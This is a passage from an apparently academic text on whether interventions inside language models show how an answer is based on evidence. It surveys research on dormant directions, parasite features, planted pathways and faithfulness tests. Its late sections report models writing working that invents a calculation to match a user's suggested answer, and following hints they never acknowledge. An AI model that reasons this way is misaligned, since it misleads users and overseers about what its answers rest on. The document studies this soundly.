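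Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted right answers better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted poorly on the changed tasks. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables aligned with these activations, whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that when two alignments have a similar IIA, the one that predicts better is preferable.

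These results are relevant to Turri's account of basing, which requires a habit. If the same activations play the same causal role on unfamiliar inputs, the model probably has a stable way of reaching its answers. But Huang and colleagues predicted whether answers were right, and a page counter also gives right answers when length matches the evidence.

Suppose that the activations paired with o4 really hold the number of pages, and that the model wrongly answers yes to a new file containing two pages of irrelevant text. One version of counterfactual simulation infers the variable's value from the model's own answer, so it would set o4 to true. Copying the activations into empty files would then produce a yes every time, as predicted, and the method would classify the wrong answer as right. A confident mistake like this is useful to the researcher because it shows that the model reached its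 answer in its usual way, on a file where that way has nothing to do with the evidence.

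## Checking that the swap uses the network's own route

Unlike an unrestricted map, a linear map can't hold a table of answers. But a swap under a linear map can still produce the predicted answer through a path that the network never uses by itself. The test itself then contains a deviant causal chain. The copied activations cause the right answer, but not in the way the network normally produces it, much as pressing start causes the water to boil in the burning microwave oven, but not in the way the oven normally heats it.

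A false pass is a fault in the experiment. If the researcher has found the wrong part of the network, she can get a false pass from a network that reasons well or from one that counts pages. A false pass therefore means that she has less evidence than she thought, but it doesn't show that the network reasons badly.

### Dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping a single direction in activation space can produce a false pass. The swap changes the answer only if the base and the source differ along that direction and changes along it affect the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. One may vary between inputs but be disconnected, meaning that it doesn't affect later layers. The other may be dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value on every ordinary input. A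 direction halfway between the two has both properties.

One example is a network that copies a number through three hidden units. The first and third units each hold the input, and the second is always zero. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the first unit has no effect on it.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source: 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
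| Base with the third unit from the source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with the direction halfway between the first two units from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the swap spreads the first unit's difference of 4 equally over the first two units. This raises the second unit to 2, and the output doubles that unit's value. Both swaps give the predicted 5, but in an ordinary run only the third unit carries the number to the output. Only the last swap is therefore deviant, and the network itself copies numbers correctly.

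Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2-small. They used DAS to look for a direction carrying the order of the two names in the name task, where the model must predict who receives an object. They searched layer 8's feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately. Earlier work had found that this block contributed little to the task. It has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers, so its units can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything later.

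| Activations copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction DAS found in the running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in the block had a much larger effect than the whole block, as we would expect of a dormant direction. Copying the whole block gives the dormant direction the source's value, which is the same as the base's. Its value changes only when we tie it to something that differs between the two. The direction in the running total, by contrast, changed most answers and kept most of its effect in a similar check.

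Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They considered the 4.2% result a failed search, since the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also pointed out that a preference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a halved preference still matters because several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, and three such parts together could change the answer.

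The effect in GPT-2-small was larger than in the example with 0.505. The model normally preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower this to roughly 6 to 1. But a researcher who relied on IIA would not have claimed to find the variable in this block, so the case shows a weakness of the preference measure more than of IIA.

The two groups also disagreed about the check in the third row of the table, which removes the ignored part of a direction and repeats the swap. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the copying network. Part of that unit's direction counts as ignored, because a change in the third unit can cancel a change in the second. Swapping only the rest of the direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the route fails the check even though the network uses it.

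This result depends on scale. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If we rescale what remains of the third unit's direction to that length, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine unit's result. Either way, the check can't tell the two apart in this network, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, and what remains of every direction lies along the same line.

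Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. They add that in a language model, the same rotation would require mixing activations from different parts of the architecture, which gives us some reason to prefer the original description.

Wu and colleagues also criticized a second experiment, on recalling facts. The other group had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS could succeed with a direction that just returns the source's answer.

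### Swaps outside the natural range

Swapping a dormant direction gives it values it never has in ordinary runs, and many other swaps also create unusual activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we give a point at the right edge the height of a point at the top, it lands outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates always produces some points outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. They also measured the effect in language models for three methods, including a version of DAS, and found that the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural ones are from each other.

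The building example shows why some of this is unavoidable. When the researcher copies "both records show an entry" into an empty file, the model's activations may still encode that the log shows no entry. No real file produces that combination, but the test requires it because the researcher is trying to change only o4.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later computation ignores the difference. For example, the swap might change only directions that no later layer uses, or only the size of a value when later layers respond just to whether it is positive. Leaving the range is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the swap. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants only to control a model's answers may not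 care which pathway produces them, but a claim about basing is about the model's own route.

In one of their examples, three units feed an output that is yes if their total is above zero. Two natural inputs produce a yes and two produce a no. The researcher tries to turn a no into a yes by adding the average difference between the yes and no activations. This works for both no inputs, but the answers alone don't show that it works through different units. For one input, the total rises to 0.25 through a unit that is also active for a natural yes. For the other, it rises to 0.5 entirely through the third unit, which is zero on all four natural inputs.

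Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural yes activations. This correction can remove good evidence along with bad. Here it eliminates both the misleading success and the genuine one, because in each case the nearest mixture lies halfway between the activations for the two natural yes inputs, and the network answers no at that point.

A swap can also change the network's behavior in ways that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, a number represents the context. The altered activations produce the intended answer when this number is below 0.75 and a third answer when it is above 0.75. In ordinary runs, the network gives the third answer only when the number is above 1. A researcher who tested swaps in only one kind of context could miss this difference.

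As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the alignment's training objective that pulls the altered activations towards the average of natural ones with the right values for every variable. When they repeated the Alpaca price experiment, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training on the term alone cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. They warn that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower.

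### Parasite features

A swap can give a misleading result even if the direction that affects the output is active in ordinary runs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The key next to the counter is" and "The keys next to the counter are". They add one neuron, whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. No other part of the model uses this value, so the model behaves as before.

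An alignment map can nevertheless pick out a direction 45 degrees from both the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. If we copy the activation along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model then appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, although it has never used gender to choose a verb.

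They define a parasite feature using two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that lack it, while a steering direction changes the output predictably when someone moves the activations along it. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, even though the two operate independently in the model.

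Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define in a deep network. They look for features that are unrelated in the training data, such as gender and verb number, and for directions that don't interact in the model's computation. In the building example, "both records show an entry" and "yes" are closely related in the data, so we could show they are independent only by checking that they don't interact in the model's computation.

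The way a linear map works explains how it can join the two directions. If we swap one coordinate, the new activations are

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. The map reads the difference between them along r and writes it along w. A rotation must read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can read along a discriminative direction and write mostly along a steering direction, with any amount of amplification.

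Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map always fits perfectly if

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × separation)

Here the threshold is how far activations must be from zero along the steering direction to fix the output, the gap is the smallest distance between any natural activation and that threshold, and max is the furthest that any natural activation lies from zero. Along the discriminative direction, the two groups lie on opposite sides of zero. The separation is the guaranteed minimum distance of either group from zero, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. The conditions require a push strong enough to change every answer when the feature differs but too weak to change any answer when it doesn't. They don't require the network to connect the two directions. Rotations can also find parasite features, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't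 amplify the difference it reads.

### A page counter with a perfect score

The case-file model could pass a test for o4 in this way even if it decides by counting pages. Suppose one direction in its activations separates files with both records from all others, but no later layer uses it. Another direction encodes the number of pages, and the model outputs yes when there are two or more. As before, each record with an entry fills one page and footage fills two. A linear map could then read the unused direction and change the page count, adding two when o4 changes from false to true and subtracting two for the reverse change.

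| Base file | Pages before | Value of o4 copied in | Pages after | Model's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | True | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Log only | 1 | True | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Both records | 2 | False | 0 | No | No |
| Both records and footage | 4 | False | 2 | Yes | Yes |

All 64 swaps between the eight combinations of evidence pass. If o4 is the same in both files, the swap changes nothing. If the base has footage but not both records, two extra pages leave the answer at yes. The page counter failed many of these swaps when the copied activations held the number of pages. Here the copied activations hold o4, but the model uses o4 only because the swap connects it to the page count.

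A longer file can expose the fault. If the base has both records plus two pages of irrelevant text, the model correctly outputs yes, so the researcher keeps the file. After a swap that sets o4 to false, the model still counts two pages and outputs yes, while the algorithm outputs no.

### Verb agreement and two-digit addition

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in trained models using maps only slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS. For each map, they rotated the activations, applied a general linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of the two.

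The first task was the false rule about gender and verbs. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps made gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, with strong effects across its layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, a map at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT2-medium, both methods multiplied the odds by 12 or 13. The results may have been similar there because plain rotations also found parasite features, which would mean that ordinary DAS is vulnerable to them too.

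The second task tested a more plausible hypothesis than that rule. It was that the model adds the ones digits and carries a one to the tens when needed. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model uses a carry variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations couldn't find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The more flexible maps found it in both the training problems and new ones.

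Three further results suggest that this was a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues first mapped how the answer changed as they moved activations within the two chosen dimensions. Natural activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject, which controls its verb, the natural activations for singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

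The researchers then removed the two dimensions from ordinary runs. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that depended on these dimensions for the carry should have done much worse. They note that later layers might compensate for the loss, so the result is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't depend on them.

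Finally, they trained maps at the same layer to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount, even though no sensible method of addition turns a carry into, for example, a 3. This is the most persuasive of the three results because it shows that the maps would have supported almost any claim about what the carry does.

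These results don't show that Llama adds badly or lacks a carry variable. The model may represent the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate. If the researchers had stopped at the successful swaps, they would have been wrong about where the carry step was, but they could still have been right that the model performs it.

### Planted pathways in four models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2-small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

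Each planted pathway consists of 24 units that switch on only when their inputs exceed the highest level reached on any benchmark prompt. The units stay off in ordinary runs and don't change the model's answers, but a swap that pushes activations above that level can switch them on. To find out whether a successful swap depended on the pathway, Liu and Chen turned it off and checked whether the answer changed back. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways for comparison.

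They then compared ways of detecting the wrong-route successes without knowing where the pathways were. The obvious idea is to measure how far the altered activations are from the nearest natural ones. Their own method instead looks at what happens later in the network:

1. For each answer, record the range of values that every later feed-forward unit takes in ordinary runs.
2. Carry out the swap and note the answer.
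3. Run the swap again, but clamp each later unit to its ordinary range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

Clamping makes no difference if the swap changed only something that later layers ignore, but it shrinks the preference if the answer came from a unit outside its normal range. A variant first moves each later layer's activations closer to the pattern of the 30 most similar natural activations.

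The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two tasks. As before, a score is the probability of a correct ranking, which here means ranking a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the planted pathway acts | Distance from natural activations | Clamping later units | Variant with natural patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units, normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
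| One existing unit | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing units | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing units, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance from the natural activations did worse than guessing in every model, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46. Swaps that succeeded by the wrong route were closer to the natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural route often needs a larger one. This result also weakens the case for using smaller divergence as a safeguard.

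Clamping worked well for the first three kinds of pathway, as expected, because they drive individual units outside their normal range. The fourth kind is harder because only the combination of values is unusual. The variant helped in most cases, but it scored 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2 on the pronoun task. Detecting such pathways is still an open problem.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

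Nothing in the training of DAS tells it to prefer the model's own route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways and measured how often the pathways supplied more than half of the preference behind a successful swap. These are the shares for the first three kinds of pathway:

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
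| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through a pathway that the model never uses on the benchmark prompts. A high IIA in these experiments would have been almost no evidence about how the model chooses a pronoun. On the verb task, where the natural signal is strong, DAS largely ignored such pathways in GPT-2-small but used them more in the larger models.

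In GPT-2-small, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers made DAS rely much less on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that came mainly through these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty had much less effect when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still came mainly through the planted pathways.

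These figures show what can happen when a shortcut exists, but they don't measure how common shortcuts are. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the usual kinds depended heavily on later units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, none did.

The exception came from restricted searches, which exclude the direction DAS found first and the directions in which the activations vary most. When Liu and Chen excluded one or four of these high-variance directions in Qwen on the verb task, about 30% of the successes (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) depended on out-of-range activity, all at the last token of the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one direction excluded depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody can confirm them by switching off a known pathway in an unmodified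 model.

A researcher who has found o4 in one place might run this kind of restricted search to look for a second copy. The Qwen results suggest that she should carefully check any copy she finds before treating it as part of the model's reasoning.

The low figures for ordinary interventions are reassuring only about pathways that push individual units out of their range. In models with planted pathways, the same measure caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded by the wrong route when individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of unit values was unusual. It also covered only feed-forward units at the last position in the text, so it could miss pathways that run through attention heads.

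### Checks in order

After a successful set of swaps for o4, the researcher can run the following checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Repeat the swaps on new files, including files padded with irrelevant text. This rules out a direction that fits only the training pairs, and the padding can expose a link from o4 to the number of pages.
2. Copy all the activations at the site between files that differ only in o4. If this has the predicted effect too, the chosen direction doesn't work only because the swap separates it from the rest of the site.
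3. Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and swap what is left. If the effect survives, it doesn't depend on information that the model can't read. If it disappears, the direction may still be genuine, as with the third unit of the copying network.
4. Train the same kind of map at the same site to make o4 control something unrelated, such as whether the model calls the suspect "he" or "she". If this fails, the map is at least not flexible enough to connect o4 to any output whatever.
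5. Remove the direction from ordinary runs, and compare the result with removing random directions. A much larger fall in accuracy rules out a direction that can control the answer but that the model doesn't need. If accuracy hardly falls, a backup may have taken over, so she should hold the other routes fixed and try again.
6. Repeat the successful swaps with later units clamped to their ordinary ranges. If the answers stay the same, they don't depend on individual units behaving abnormally.
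7. Repeat them with later layers moved towards natural patterns of activity. This rules out some abnormal combinations of normal values, but it missed many of the planted ones.
8. Plant a hidden pathway in a copy of the model and run the same checks on the copy. If they miss it, passing them on the original doesn't rule out a pathway of that kind.

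## What the tests have found in language models

Many of the experiments described so far used small networks, artificial puzzles or pathways that researchers had planted. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 instead changed activations in ordinary language models while the models looked up facts in a prompt or worked towards an answer in steps. None was designed to test for basing, but each compared a reasoning procedure with at least one alternative, so we can ask which forms of deviance its swaps rule out.

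### Looking up a fact in the prompt

The case-file model has to find the right door log before it can use it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this kind of lookup in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

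The hypothesis was that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, in order of appearance. When it reached the question, it would use the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label of the matching drink, "second". It would then use that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The obvious alternative is that the model carries the word "coffee" itself forward to the end of the prompt.

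To separate the two, the researchers used a source story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from this story into the original one. When they did this beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as it would if it had received the source's answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations carried the label "first", which the model used to fetch the first drink in the original story.

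Changing the label changed the answer, so the step isn't idle. The result also rules out the possibility that the site was so late in the model that it simply held the source's answer. The order label isn't a wrong feature like the page count, even though it isn't evidence about what is in a cup. It only determines which sentence the answer comes from, and that sentence is good evidence, whereas the page counter never goes back to a record.

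Another of their experiments shows how easily a researcher could mistake a working step for an idle one. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does, and if she can't, the correct answer about the other's container is "unknown". The researchers copied activations from a story where she can see into one where she can't:

| Activations copied | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
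|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone. Prakash and colleagues think that in these layers the model matches a copy of a label in the sentence with another copy in the question, so swapping only one leaves the two mismatched. A researcher who tested those layers one site at a time would have concluded that the model didn't use the sentence.

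All these experiments used only two-character stories that the model answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about partial routes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a partial route by using longer lists. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

Their swaps distinguish three ways a model could find a fact. Suppose the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copy the last token's activations from the source run into the base run, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

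| What the copied activations carry | Answer to the base after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the matching clause (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing the answer depends on | Tea |

Each hypothesis therefore predicts a different result for the same swap. Only the third row is ambiguous, because "pie" could also mean that the activations already held the finished answer. To check this, the researchers changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the base. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the swap no longer produced the source's answer, but the same swap one layer later did. So the earlier activations held a pointer to the answer, which can't retrieve a word that is missing from the base.

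With 20 people in the list, position controlled Gemma's answers at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. The name and the pointer accounted for many of the other answers in the middle, and most of the remaining ones came from clauses close to the right position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three in one causal model and fitted its weights to the results of 1.2 million swaps. On held-out combinations of positions, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used position alone, which had worked for two or three people, scored 0.44 here, lower than the 0.50 from treating all 20 people as equally likely.

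Using three methods at once isn't deviant, since each is a sound way to find the right clause. The model's imprecise tracking of position is more worrying. Suppose a case file lists door logs for 20 people, and the model relies partly on the log next to the suspect's. If both logs show an entry, the model gets the right answer partly from someone else's movements. Removing the suspect's log might not reveal this, because the answer could still change, so an investigator should also include files in which the neighbouring logs disagree. Long files need separate tests. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler, position became almost useless in the first half of the list and the name had less effect.

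### Answers that go through an intermediate step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, on a question that takes two facts to answer. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues with "Austin", either by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by repeating a memorized association between the two cities.

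The researchers first trained a more readable imitation of the model, with 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. They used it to trace which features led to "Austin", then tested the resulting hypothesis on Claude itself. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

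So the "Texas" step did affect the answer. But the imitation also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the researchers concluded that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut. The California swap left "Dallas" in place, so at the strengths they used, the two-step route outweighed whatever the shortcut contributed. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run. Turning down "Dallas" can't separate the routes, because both begin there. Separating them would require blocking one and holding the other fixed, as with the case file in which all the evidence agrees.

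This is also weaker evidence than an ordinary interchange intervention. The researchers chose how strongly to turn features up or down, and some substitutes that weren't US states needed a stronger adjustment, which could take activations outside their natural range. They also demonstrated the effect on selected prompts instead of measuring accuracy over many pairs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

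In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate step on many more inputs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" Researchers already knew that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, so the model could plausibly answer by moving six places round the circle. Or it could add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then convert that to February.

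Both procedures give February, but their intermediate results can differ when two questions share an answer. For example, four months after May and thirteen months after August are both September. If the model works on the circle, its intermediate result is the same for both questions, but if it adds the numbers, it gets 9 for the first and 21 for the second.

The researchers used DAS to find the activations that carried the result, then copied them from questions about months into plain sums such as "a + b =". The model gave different numbers, such as 9 and 21, for questions whose answer is the same month. It gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, made the model answer "February". Swaps in this direction succeeded about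 as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention.

The model did arrange the months in a circle, but it didn't use the circle for the addition. A probe could find the circle at the word for the month in every layer. The model combines the two numbers at the end of the prompt in layer 18, but a probe couldn't reliably find a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. Someone who had only looked at how the model arranges the months would probably have chosen the wrong algorithm.

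This study also comes closest to the test that Wedgwood's account requires, which is to check whether the model uses the same mechanism on other questions. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 units in layer 18 that contribute to plain sums. The units that matter for months, weekdays and hours are all among these 28, except one for hours. Setting the 28 units to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in that layer's feed-forward block reduced it only to 86%. A shared mechanism is good evidence that the model has a general way of adding, although all four tasks are addition.

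The swaps don't explain how the model converts 14 to February, and its reasoning could be deviant there. This step often goes wrong. For example, the model gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. But when the researchers copied the intermediate result from questions the model got wrong into plain sums, it gave the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases. The researchers would have missed this, the clearest sign of where the reasoning fails, if they had kept only the questions the model answered correctly.

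### Working that starts from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a deviant case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had done this by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives the user's answer of 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the angle is in degrees.

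The features showed that Claude had arrived at 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Turning down the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Claude's written working ended at that answer instead. In the same check on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it always got the square root right, whatever the user suggested.

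The written working presents 0.8 as a reason for 4, but Claude had derived 0.8 from 4. A student would be doing the same thing if she copied a pendulum's period from a classmate, calculated the length that would produce it, and recorded that length as a measurement. Even if her calculation were correct, the length wouldn't be a reason to believe the period.

An interchange test on the last step alone might miss this. If someone replaced 0.8 with 0.6 in the working, Claude might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, as the proper procedure would. The fault lies in where 0.8 came from, just as the fault in Flowerree's lottery ticket example lies in where the premises came from.

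The final answer may still have had a good basis. If a user has worked something out by hand, that is some evidence for the result. A model that answered "4, because you say you calculated it" would be relying on testimony, which could be a sound basis if the user is reliable. But the model's working attributes the answer to a calculation that never happened, so it will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how well supported the answer is.

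Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method also couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the same fault on a larger scale. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, once without a hint and once with a hint for each possible answer. The hints cited an expert, put the answer into an earlier reply that the model appeared to have given, or hid it in a tag labelled as the correct choice. They call the model's reasoning motivated if it switches to the hinted answer, and aligned if it would have given that answer without the hint.

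The hint in the earlier reply was the most effective, and the hidden tag was the least effective. Models went along with the hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where there is usually a calculation to follow.

They then trained probes to tell motivated from aligned cases, using only written reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano, another language model, did after reading all the reasoning, and probes applied at the end did better. In Qwen and Gemma, a probe applied at the end could also identify the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy, even when the model hadn't chosen it.

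A hint was still present in the model's activations when the model didn't follow it, so finding a hint there doesn't show that it caused the answer. Comparing runs with and without the hint gives better evidence. The researchers had the model always choose its most likely next token, so a change of answer between runs must have come from the hint rather than from random sampling.

However, there may be more undetected deviance in the aligned cases, where the hint agrees with the answer the model gives without it. The model may have reasoned to that answer both times, or it may have relied on the hint when there was one and reasoned only when there wasn't. Comparing the answers can't distinguish these possibilities, which is the problem of overdetermination again. A researcher could test for this by replacing only the activations that carry the hint with ones from a run with a different hint.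 If the answer changes, it depended at least in part on the hint.

Cornish and Rogers (2025) measured how often a model acknowledges the hints it uses. They gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek R1, which is trained to write out its reasoning. R1 acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. A reader who assumed that R1 used only the hints it acknowledged would therefore be misled mostly when its answer was right, and would then have little reason to check the reasoning.

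*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with hints make written reasoning look less trustworthy than it is. The objection has some merit, because leaving out a hint is a smaller fault than inventing a calculation. A model might mention only steps it actually worked through and still be swayed by a hint when choosing between them. But if the claim is that the model based its answer on the reasoning it wrote, the omission matters whenever the hint decided the answer.

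### What outward behaviour can settle

Some researchers draw conclusions about basing from behaviour alone. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, published in March 2026, uses two tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed a problem, proposed a fix and tested it. In the first, Claude tried to make compiled programs run faster. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the second, it adjusted the settings for training an image classifier. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, and its changes helped 60% of the time.

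On one program, for example, Claude proposed a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, Claude recognized that a new optimizer had made training unstable. It tried to fix this by limiting the size of each update, but the error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

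The paper takes these mismatches to show that the basing relation is missing, but neither result supports that conclusion. 

The explanations in the first task were false, but an action can be based on a false belief. If a driver takes a side road because she thinks there is a queue on the motorway, that belief is her reason even if the motorway is clear and she arrives early by luck. Similarly, Claude might have made its change entirely because of its mistaken idea about cache misses.

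In the second task, the diagnosis was correct but the remedy failed, as sometimes happens with good doctors. Llama's mistakes about months show how this can happen inside a model. It often had the right sum but gave the wrong month because of an error between those two steps. To find out whether Claude's remedies depended on its diagnoses, someone would have to change a diagnosis and see whether the remedy changed too.

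*From Evidence to Belief* (April 2025) does change the evidence, so it reveals more about what the answers depend on. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o school mathematics problems with different kinds of supporting text and measured how often the answers were right.

| Text supplied with the problem | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 24% |
| Correct working | 95.1% | 97% |
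| Wrong working that ends in the right answer | 84.3% | 54% |
| Working for a different problem | 6.6% | 19.5% |

Both models were much more accurate when given correct working, but the first two rows alone can't show whether they were following it. GPT-3.5-turbo did almost as well when the working was wrong but ended in the right answer, so its answers in those cases can't have depended much on whether the working supported them. GPT-4o lost far more accuracy, so it was apparently more sensitive to the quality of the reasoning.

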